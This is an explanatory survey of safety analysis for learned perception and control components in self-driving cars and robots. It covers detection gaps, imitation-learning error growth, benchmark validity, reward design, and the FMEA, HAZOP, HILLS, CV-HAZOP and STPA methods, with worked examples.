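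Engineers can also use the same arithmetic to calculate how hard the car must brake once it finally detects the object. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes this peak deceleration as a measure of how serious a missed detection is. If the person is 43 metres away when first visible, an immediate response requires a deceleration of about 4.6 m/s². A half-second delay raises this to 6.0 m/s² and a full second to 8.6 m/s², which exceeds the 8 m/s² limit that *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses for a passenger car on a dry road. Delay also matters in a robot cell, where a worker walking towards the arm at 1.4 m/s gets 0.7 metres closer in half a second.

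A missed detection matters less when braking could not have prevented the collision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts a collision as preventable by braking only if the need to brake arose early enough, which at 20 m/s means about 3.7 seconds before contact. Most collisions on its simulated routes did not meet this criterion, so even a perfect detector could not have prevented them by braking alone.

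The length of a gap in detection usually matters more than the average miss rate, because trackers can bridge short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If two detectors each have a 10% miss rate over 140 images, the tracker never loses the vehicle with the one that misses every tenth image, but the car crashes with the one that misses 14 images in a row.

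A detector that misses an object in one image is likely to miss it in the next, because successive images show nearly the same scene. The probability of a given run of 14 misses can therefore be far higher than $0.1^{14}$, or one in a hundred trillion, which it would be if misses were independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes a car that a laser-based detector kept missing, probably because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Likewise, a pedestrian whose reflective strips cause misses would be wearing them in every image.

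Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to test the effect of gaps in detection. They took the open-source driving software Apollo, replaced its perception with the true positions of all objects, and then deleted objects for chosen lengths of time while the car followed another vehicle to a red light. More frequent detection improved the share of runs without a collision only up to about 75%, after which it made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

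A gap in detection can also cause harm after it ends. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds during motorway driving. When the car detected it again, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

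In some designs, however, scattered errors are the greater danger. *CarlaNCAP* requires three consecutive detections before the car brakes, to avoid false alarms. A detector that missed every third image would find the person 67% of the time but never trigger the brakes. In another experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues, the software detected a crossing pedestrian in every image but repeatedly failed to link the detection to the previous one, so it could not work out the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of a lost link approached one half, the software no longer predicted the crossing and did not brake. Engineers can therefore tell little about safety from a miss rate unless they also know the order of the misses and what the next piece of software does with them.

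### How small errors grow

A steering controller partly determines its own future inputs, unlike a detector, whose mistakes do not change where pedestrians stand. Suppose a network that learned to steer from recordings of good drivers turns slightly too far to the right. The next image shows the road from an angle that is rare in the recordings, so the next steering command is likely to be worse.

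Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast this can get out of hand. Consider a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Over the whole task, the chances of a first mistake then add up to at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake the learner may be in situations that the training data never covered, where nothing is guaranteed, so it can pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

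$$\text{extra cost compared with the expert} \le T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

The remedy is to collect corrective data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a controller on the expert's recordings and let it run. The expert then states the right action for every situation the controller got into, and the developers add these examples to the data and train again on everything. They repeat this many times and keep the version that does best in validation. The bound becomes

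$$\text{extra cost compared with the expert} \le u\,\varepsilon T$$

plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, $T$ = 100 and $u$ = 1, the first bound is 1 and the second is 0.01. For a task ten times as long they are 100 and 0.1.

The comparison somewhat overstates the second method's advantage. Its $\varepsilon$ is an error rate in the situations the learner reaches, which may well be harder than the expert's, and the guarantee needs a number of training rounds that grows with $uT$. The advantage also depends on the expert's ability to recover from a mistake. If a car has drifted a little within its lane, a good driver can correct that in a few steps and $u$ is small, but if one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, $u$ is as large as the number of steps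 left in the task and the advantage disappears.

Both results are worst cases. Ross and colleagues note that the total error does grow with $T^2$ in some problems, but in many tasks it grows more slowly. For steering, the theory may be too optimistic, because it counts an action as right only if it equals the expert's, and a learned steering angle almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in such tasks the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the machine is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. This result applies to controllers that respond smoothly to their inputs and learn only from recordings. The growth can be avoided if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, and more complicated controllers, such as those that commit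 to several actions at a time, did better in the paper's simulations. When the machine itself is unstable, recordings alone are never enough to prevent exponential growth.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested recent driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. In an offline (open-loop) test, a model plans a path from a recorded scene and a program scores the plan without moving a car. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan and the model has to continue from wherever the car ends up. Four of the models produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of turns offline. When six models drove in simulators reconstructed from real recordings, they completed only 36% of turns on average, even though the rules were more lenient. Most failures had nothing to do with traffic, and often the car left the road.

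One of their measurements comes close to the $\varepsilon$ of the theory. Inside junctions, the plans of a model called garage went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of images when the car was where the human driver had been, and in 12% when the model had driven there by itself.

Gao and colleagues then turned the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. This made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, but only when the car was turned to one particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. In 71 failed turns, they also rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2 degrees, and 36 of the turns then succeeded. Rotating the plans by the same amount in a random direction made only three succeed. The models could recover from such errors on the approach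 but corrected them too little inside the junction.

Corrective data substantially improved a lane-keeping model that was not designed for junctions. Training on recordings of human driving raised its success rate from 19% to 51%, and further training with DAgger, which adds corrective examples from the model's own driving, raised it to 76%. The DAgger stage also included hand-written speed rules. Removing the rules did not affect the turns, but removing the examples from the model's own driving lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across three simulators. In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the model to return. It learned to correct for the pushes but got no better at the turns it drove by itself. This fits the theory that useful examples come from situations the controller actually gets into, though the experiment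 covered only one model. DAgger still left much of the problem unsolved, since even the improved model failed about half the turns in the other two simulators.

### What offline scores leave out

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Offline tests often penalise a plan that differs from the human driver's but is equally good, and they usually don't account for how other road users would react.

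*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a planner without camera images. The planner received its own speed and acceleration, a driving command and stored impressions of earlier drives through the same place, so it could have information about a crosswalk but not about anyone on it. On the offline benchmark NAVSIM, it scored 91.1 out of 100, against 93.7 for the same planner with cameras. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with longer routes and interactive traffic, it completed 9.5% of routes without a violation, against 30.5% with cameras. Closed-loop testing alone is not enough, because on a third closed-loop benchmark with mostly straight, simple routes, the planner scored 32.2 without cameras and 36.4 with them.

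Some offline scores do predict driving quality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average distance from the human path did not reliably predict the Bench2Drive driving score. Its correlation with that score was −0.36 across seven models, whereas a useful distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation. NAVSIM's overall score, which also accounts for collisions, road boundaries and progress, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

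The part of the NAVSIM score that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, while the part that measures progress reached 0.83. One reason is that all eight models had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, a range too narrow to separate them well. Another is that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. The model SafeDrive had the best results on every safety measure but came fifth in the driving score. A high driving score is thus a poor substitute for a count of dangerous events, even in closed loop. For detectors, however, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that a measure of whether the detector's boxes fully cover the real objects, as seen from the car, correlated strongly with collision rates in closed-loop simulation when combined with a standard detection score.

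Even perfect detection would not guarantee braking. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, at points the car would reach within two seconds, and compared each model's plan with and without the obstacle. Two of the six models write a short text about the scene before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text nearly always included the pedestrian and an instruction to slow or stop, but most of the planned paths did not slow the car enough. Even in the most favourable condition, with a person standing two seconds ahead, 62% of the better model's plans were unsafe. The test was offline, so it could not show whether later plans would have braked harder in the little time left.

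### Rewards that favour danger

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can be dangerous even when there is no initial error to compound, because it does exactly what its reward favours, as the aircraft did.

The simple reward described earlier for planning a car's path, which pays for progress and gives −1 for a collision, can illustrate this. Suppose that driving on at full speed earns 1 point if nothing happens, and that slowing down for a partly hidden crossing earns 0.8 and removes all danger. If the probability of a collision at full speed is $q$, the expected reward for driving on is

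$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-1) = 1 - 2q$$

This is more than 0.8 whenever $q$ is below 0.1, so a perfectly trained planner would accept a risk of almost one in ten of hitting someone. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 1, it would slow down at any risk above about one in 5,000, but it might then hardly move in dense traffic. The designer's choice of penalty determines how much collision risk the planner accepts, even if nobody has thought of it that way. Because the output is optimal under the reward, a check for deviations from the training objective will not detect the problem.

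In other cases the reward provides almost no training in how to escape danger, although it does not favour danger. Theodoridis and colleagues examined two driving models before and after reinforcement training that used the NAVSIM score as the reward. ReCogDrive's score rose from 86.5 to 90.8, but its safety gain from seeing a stationary car ahead shrank from 4.9 to 3.3 percentage points. For SimWAM, this gain shrank from 6.1 to 4.1 points. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop work in which this kind of offline reward training also traded safety margin for progress.

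Emergencies are rare in the training scenes, and adding more may not be enough, since trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. In a test of ReCogDrive on 300 dangerous scenes, with 32 plans sampled for each, training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes. Showing the model examples of hard braking worked. After a short round of this training, its safety score in real scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead rose from 6.8 to 54.2 out of 100, and its NAVSIM score barely changed.

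### When people stop watching

Many machines rely on a person to catch the software's errors. In Salay and colleagues' example, described earlier, a driver trusts automated steering too much. That driver is part of the control loop because the driver is its last safeguard. If an inattentive driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in that time, which is more than its braking distance.

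Fewer errors can make people less attentive. A driver who has not had to intervene for a year has less reason to watch the road than one who has to correct the steering every few kilometres. In a robot cell, a worker who has seen the arm slow down a hundred times may walk in without looking. The machine's behaviour also influences how far people trust it. Salay and colleagues cite research on how a robot's style of movement affects trust but do not measure the effect themselves, so engineers cannot use their paper to estimate how much less attention people would pay after a given reduction in errors.

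None of the four hazard contribution modes describes this mechanism, because it can build up while every output is accurate, expected and harmless. One ordinary error can then cause a crash. At the roadworks with the removed lane markings, an attentive driver might notice the drift and steer back, although Smith and colleagues remark that such places confuse even experienced drivers. The hazard entry "the car leaves its lane" is therefore incomplete unless it also states that nobody is ready to take the wheel.

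## How do failure tables and guide words find hazards in a learned component?

The standard bottom-up failure table comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and the guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers now apply both of these decades-old methods to learned components. The German car industry association, VDA (2025), includes both among its standard methods.

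### Scoring failures in a table

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides FMEA into four tasks. The analysts set the scope, list the ways each part can fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, and score it. The scores for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$) usually run from 1 to 10, and their product is the risk priority number:

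$$\text{risk priority number} = S \times O \times D$$

A high detection score means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. On the scale in *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016), a 2 means the checks have a 76% to 85% chance of catching the failure, and a 10 means they have at most a 5% chance. The team then deals with the highest numbers first.

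A row for the person detector in the robot cell might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | S | O | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a worker standing behind a pallet | Few such images in the training data | Arm stays at full speed with the worker within reach | Accuracy test before installation | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

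The severity score is fairly easy to defend because engineers know the arm's weight and speed, but the occurrence score is a guess. If the team chose 6 instead of 3 for occurrence, the product would double to 432, and the row could move to the top of the list.

For hardware, engineers can base occurrence scores on past evidence. The radiography analysts took theirs from a regulator's inspections, servicing records and their own field experience. Such evidence is useful because a new cable wears out much as earlier cables did. A detector, which does not wear out, misses a worker when the pose, the clothing and the pallet combine in a way it cannot handle, so the failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs in this particular factory hall. Records from another hall are a poor guide, and retraining the detector can make even the hall's own records obsolete.

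Test results alone do not determine the occurrence score either. Suppose the detector misses the worker in 2% of test images of this kind. Workers step behind the pallet 20 times a day and stay for five seconds, during which the camera takes 50 images. If the misses are independent, the detector will almost never miss a worker for a whole visit. If they depend entirely on the worker's pose and clothing, it will miss the worker throughout 2% of visits, or about twice in five days. The same test result could therefore justify the lowest occurrence score or one of the highest.

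An average score can also hide large errors close to the tested cases. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) trained a network to outline the liver in CT images. It scored 0.857 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, but a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice clearly spoiled the outline. They computed the change to cause an error, so the experiment does not show how often such errors arise by themselves. They still recommend FMEA to clinics because it covers the whole clinical workflow, where many faulty outcomes originate without any technical failure. They recommend using it together with fault trees, which trace an unwanted outcome back to its causes.

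Some researchers have tried to make the scores less subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes a study that used 1,532 recorded failures to train models that predict them. This approach is little help with a new detector, which has no such records.

Multiplying the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection can also give very different failures the same score. A rare but deadly failure that no check would catch scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, and a frequent nuisance can score 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, reports that the joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with lookup tables in 2019 because of its mathematical problems. Engineers still need an occurrence rating to use the tables.

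### A failure table for the training process

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) analyse the development process instead of the finished network. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use for production lines, to eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. Their template lists possible failures, causes and known remedies for each step, with guide words as prompts. In data preparation, for example, "missing" points to badly handled gaps in the data, which can bias the model, and the remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. Slow data collection could mean that a model trains on images from the wrong season.

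The template gives safety assessors a familiar format for work that they may otherwise find hard to follow, but some of its remedies are weak. When developers have derived poor input quantities from the raw data, it recommends documenting the transformations, which makes the mistake easier to find but does not correct it. Schmitt and colleagues' 2025 paper contains no trial of the method and leaves a demonstration of its benefits to later work.

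The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The usual criteria for the three scores had proved ambiguous for machine learning, so the team wrote new ones. It also added a stage for constructing the correct answers or reward signals, and a "Step Zero" in which developers define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system. Step Zero is useful because, as described earlier, it is difficult to judge how severe a development error is.

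### Guide words

HAZOP originated at Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). Analysts who use it assume that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent, so they search for deviations.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, describes the guide-word procedure. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, each standing for one function, such as a pump that moves liquid. They choose attributes of each node, such as flow, and combine every attribute with every guide word. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". Where a deviation could do harm, the team records the hazard, its possible causes and its mitigations, which make the deviation rarer or its consequences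 milder.

The same procedure works for a signal. Suppose the camera software in the robot cell sends the controller one number, the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows the arm whenever that distance falls below 2 metres.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Possible cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No distance arrives although a worker is near | Arm may stay at full speed | Broken cable, or a missed detection | Stop the arm if no message arrives; add a second kind of sensor |
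| More | Signal gives 3 m when the worker is 1.5 m away | Arm stays at full speed | Pallet hides the worker's legs and upsets the estimate | Larger safety margin |
| Late | Signal gives the distance of half a second ago | A walking worker is 0.7 m closer than the signal indicates | Overloaded processor | Time stamp on every value; stop the arm if the value is too old |
| Other than | Signal gives the distance to a trolley, while a worker stands closer | Arm responds to the wrong object | Software takes the trolley for a person and misses the worker | Slow down for any large object nearby |

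The guide word "no" covers two different failures here. If the cable breaks, messages stop arriving and a simple timer can halt the arm. If the detector fails to detect the worker, it keeps sending valid messages that nobody is there, so the timer never triggers. A team that considered only the cable would fill in the row but miss the failure that machine learning introduces.

This table does not require occurrence scores, so a team can use HAZOP to find a hazard well before anyone can estimate how often it will arise. The team will still need another way to decide which rows matter most.

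### Adapting the words to cameras and robots

*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* concluded that analysts must adapt HAZOP for vehicles, because the standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, examined each standard guide word and found that most suit camera-based recognition once analysts reinterpret them. "As well as" then means detecting an object that is not there, as when a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry. "Other than" means assigning an object to the wrong class, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

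They dropped "before" and "after" and added "intermittent", which covers objects that the software repeatedly detects and loses, or keeps reclassifying. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software repeatedly reclassified her in the last seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes, although she was crossing the road. The addition seems well chosen, because in the simulations described earlier the length of a gap in detection mattered more than the average miss rate.

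Molloy and McDermid apply the guide words to a particular scenario, which specifies the type of road, the weather and the other vehicles, because most deviations are dangerous only in some circumstances. The number of combinations can become very large. To limit this number, they suggest modelling the system at a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word gives the same results as an earlier one, as "less" often does after "no".

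They also respond to the complaint that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway. They point out that these malfunctions have reached cars on the road. That is a good reason to look harder, but it isn't evidence that a HAZOP team would have found them. At the time, the only trial under way was on a small delivery robot in a university building.

SHARD, a simpler variant from the 1990s, examines only the information passed between components. Molloy and McDermid thought it too simple for camera images because it assumes plain flows such as single numbers. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) nevertheless uses it for a medical robot, after redefining its guide words in terms of a "robotic service", which may include sensing, deciding or acting to support a person. The paper cautions that the result depends on how creatively analysts apply the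 guide words and how thoroughly they follow up causes and consequences.

### HILLS and its three levels

HILLS, a method developed by Qi and colleagues, also applies guide words to the training process and the network itself. It splits the machine into three levels and applies HAZOP to each one separately. The system level covers the user, the hardware and data transmission. The life-cycle level covers activities such as collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings and deploying the model. At the inner level, the nodes are parts of the network. Each layer is a node in a network of up to five layers, and analysts group layers into blocks in a larger one.

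Qi and colleagues redefined three standard guide words for the life-cycle level. "More" and "less", which chemical engineers apply to volumes of liquid, now refer to amounts of data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They also added five words for the life-cycle and inner levels:

| New guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value |
| Invalid | Invalid data value or flow, which may conflict with other components |
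| Incomplete | Incomplete data value |
| Perturbed | Data that an outside attacker has altered |
| Incapable | Data that nobody can fully label |

The guide word "perturbed" extends the search to deliberate attacks, which the original HAZOP was not designed to find. The other guide words overlap a lot, so one team could easily record a problem under "incomplete" while another records the same problem under "part of".

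Their example is an underwater robot that finds a dock with its camera and the object detector YOLO, and then steers into it. Four rows, slightly reworded, give an idea of the tables:

| Level | Node and deviation | Hazard, latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission: no action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor data briefly missing | Acoustic guidance |
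| Life cycle | Labelling: wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Human labelling mistake | Plausibility check on labels |
| Life cycle | Data collection: attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Check on where the data came from |
| Inner | Feature extraction: wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring values into one | Suitable type of pooling |

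Only the system-level row describes a movement. If the robot takes no action, the current can push it off course and into an unsafe area. Entries on the other two levels are "latent hazards", which Qi and colleagues think cannot lead directly to a mishap because they involve no hardware.

### Linking the levels

Separate tables are of limited use unless engineers can connect them. Qi and colleagues propose starting with entries that share a guide word. If the life-cycle table contains "no localisation" and the system table contains "no action", the team should consider whether one causes the other. Qi and colleagues extend the rule to pairs in which one guide word includes the other, such as "no" and "part of", and to guide words with similar meanings.

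The rule gives a team a starting point, but it will miss many links. For example, wrong labels in the training data could make the detector overlook the dock, so that the robot takes no action. The rule would miss this link because the guide words "wrong" and "no" are neither identical nor similar. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guide words is quite subjective and that their rule works only in the ideal case where experts have used identical ones.

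Their other proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events that influence each other and a table gives the probability of each event for every state of the events that point to it. With invented numbers, suppose that the chance of badly labelled data is 0.1. Accuracy turns out low with probability 0.6 if the labels are bad and 0.1 if they are good. The overall probability of low accuracy is then

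$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

If a test reveals low accuracy, the probability that bad labels are present rises from 0.1 to 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4, so it is sensible to check the labels.

In HILLS the events are threats, causes and mitigations. A threat can have causes on both the life-cycle and the inner level, and evidence about how well a mitigation works can change the estimate for a cause. Qi and colleagues drew only a fragment of such a network, with illustrative probabilities. They left out the system level because they found its concepts too abstract to turn into variables, so the network does not include the robot's movements. Real probabilities would have to come from experts. The problem with the occurrence score is worse here, because an event with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities instead of one score.

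### What a faulty layer reveals about the machine

Even with good links, the inner level is hard to use for finding hazards, because an engineer can seldom predict from a fault in one layer what the machine will do. An unsuitable pooling setting might make the robot overlook the dock or detect one that does not exist, or it might have no effect because later layers compensate. Several inner-level rows give only "wrong outputs" as the latent hazard, which fits all kinds of error.

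Qi and colleagues partly accept this when they call such faults latent. They respond by working downwards from the system level, assuming that mitigation is easier at higher levels. Analysts may stop before the inner level once they have found and mitigated every hazard elsewhere. When the network has already produced a wrong output, Qi and colleagues suggest explanation methods that locate the layers most responsible.

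This makes the inner level more convincing for diagnosing known errors than for discovering unknown ones. The stopping rule sensibly saves effort, but somebody has to judge that no hazard remains. The underwater case offers no way to check that judgement, because it consists of completed tables that Qi and colleagues did not compare with the robot's actual behaviour. They chose HAZOP over STPA, the best-known control-loop method, because they considered HAZOP easier to carry out and to communicate.

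### A checklist for test images

Engineers can also use guide words to decide what a test set should contain. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision as a whole, which took them a year. They followed the light from its source through the air and off the objects in the scene into the camera, and then the data into the software. Along this path they defined seven locations with 52 parameters. Applying 17 guide words to each parameter gave 884 combinations, from which the experts derived 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings.

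One entry combines "no" with the texture of an object. A blank wall looks the same everywhere, so software that compares the images of two cameras cannot match points in one image to points in the other. Another entry combines "spatial periodic" with the positions of objects, because software can confuse identical objects in a regular row. Zendel and colleagues call these entries hazards, but most are closer to triggering conditions.

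They tried the list on stereo vision, in which software calculates distances from two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task and then searched three widely used test sets for them:

| Test set | Image pairs | Relevant entries found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

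A program could therefore do well on all of KITTI without being tested on three quarters of the difficulties the experts considered relevant. Each missing entry also roughly describes a test image that should be added.

Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo programs on the three sets to check that the entries cause difficulty. In all 18 combinations, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same error rates as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI figures are less reliable because reference distances exist for only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas. The six programs followed hand-written matching rules, so the result may not apply to trained detectors.

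The experiment supports the entries on the list, but it cannot show how many are missing. By 2018 the list had grown to about 1,500 entries (Murschitz, 2018, *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*).

Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, extended the list to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and which car makers often add to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. Five experts wrote 136 lidar entries and linked each one to an existing camera entry. The team then looked for joint failures in A2D2, a set of driving recordings from Audi. Image classifiers searched about 41,000 frames for three camera problems, and people checked the lidar data in the 3,455 frames that the classifiers had picked out:

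| Camera problem | Frames | Lidar also degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
| Particles, such as spray | 639 | 426 (67%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 52 (42%) | 14 |

The low figure for overexposure is less reassuring than it seems, because many of those frames merely show a bright sky, where lidar has nothing to measure. The figure for particles is more informative, because many of those frames show spray from cars on wet motorways, where the lidar data is missing parts of the road and the vehicles. An engineer who multiplied the two sensors' miss rates as though they were independent would greatly overstate the protection that lidar provides in spray.

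## How does analysing the control loop find unsafe commands?

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the commands a controller can give, such as "brake" or "stop the arm", and work out when each would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed the method from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system. Control can be lost because a part breaks or because parts that all work as designed interact in unsafe ways.

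The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent and was lost. Its software had to switch the engines off as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in these sensors. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A table with one row for each part that can fail could easily miss this hazard, because no part failed.

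The control loop also includes people. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landing in a crosswind in Moscow touched down so softly that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a motorway embankment.

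Analysing the control loop suits learned components, whose failures are hard to define, because analysts only have to record that the car did not brake when it should have.

### The four steps

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should refer to a component. For example, "the car is too close to a person for its speed" is a hazard that brake failure could cause.

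In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. For emergency braking, the driver is at the top, the braking software is below, and the brakes and the moving car are at the bottom. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback, such as camera images, radar signals and the warning light that the driver sees.

In the third step, the analysts search for unsafe control actions, and in the fourth they examine why someone or something might give such a command. They then turn the results into safety requirements. If these lead to a new controller, such as an automatic distance warning, the analysts repeat the process with the changed diagram, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which uses language models for part of the work.

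### Four ways a brake command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The context is essential because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. A complete entry states the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the hazard.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead. With immediate braking at 6 m/s², the car stops after 33 metres. The four types of unsafe control action then look like this, with one extra row because a command can also be too weak:

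| Type | What the braking software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Sends no brake command while the pedestrian is in the car's path | Car hits the pedestrian at 72 km/h |
| Given | Commands full braking on an empty motorway with a lorry close behind | Lorry may hit the car |
| Given, but too weak | Commands only 4 m/s² | Car hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts braking one second late | Car hits the pedestrian at 46 km/h |
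| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes for one second, releases the brakes for one second, then brakes again | Car hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h |

In the last row, the car covers 17 metres in the first second as it slows to 14 m/s, then another 14 metres while the brakes are off. That leaves 9 metres, but the car needs 16 to stop. A tracker that briefly loses the pedestrian could cause this gap in braking. Braking for too long is also dangerous, for example if the car stays stopped in a fast lane after the pedestrian has gone.

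The table shows where requirements conflict. An engineer could prevent the early release by making the software keep braking for two seconds after the last detection, but every false alarm would then also cause at least two seconds of braking. A more sensitive detector makes a missing command less likely but an unnecessary one more likely.

Analysts must keep a row even when a safeguard exists. The driver might notice the pedestrian and brake, but Leveson and Thomas require analysts to consider the worst case, in which the driver is looking elsewhere. Analysts don't have to guess a probability at this stage, which avoids the problem of the occurrence score in failure tables.

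Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe command as "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command is either missing or given, and if given it can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the claim doesn't cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe, which are unlimited and which analysts have to think of themselves. For example, "no brake command while a pedestrian is in the path" includes the pedestrian in reflective strips from the insurance institute's tests, but the four types would not lead a team to think of the strips.

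### From the command to its causes

In the fourth step, the analysts consider two kinds of scenario. In one, the controller gives the unsafe command because of wrong feedback, a missing requirement, a design error or a broken part. In the other, it gives the right command but the machine does not carry it out, for example when the software commands full braking on ice.

Many scenarios of the first kind involve the process model, the controller's internal picture of what it controls. A driver has a mental picture of the road, and braking software may have a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the software can follow its rules perfectly and still not brake. Analysts have to keep this cause out of the description of the unsafe control action, which should refer to the real situation. They should write "does not brake while a pedestrian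 is in the path", not "does not brake because it has classified the pedestrian as a reflection", which would commit them to one cause before they had looked for others.

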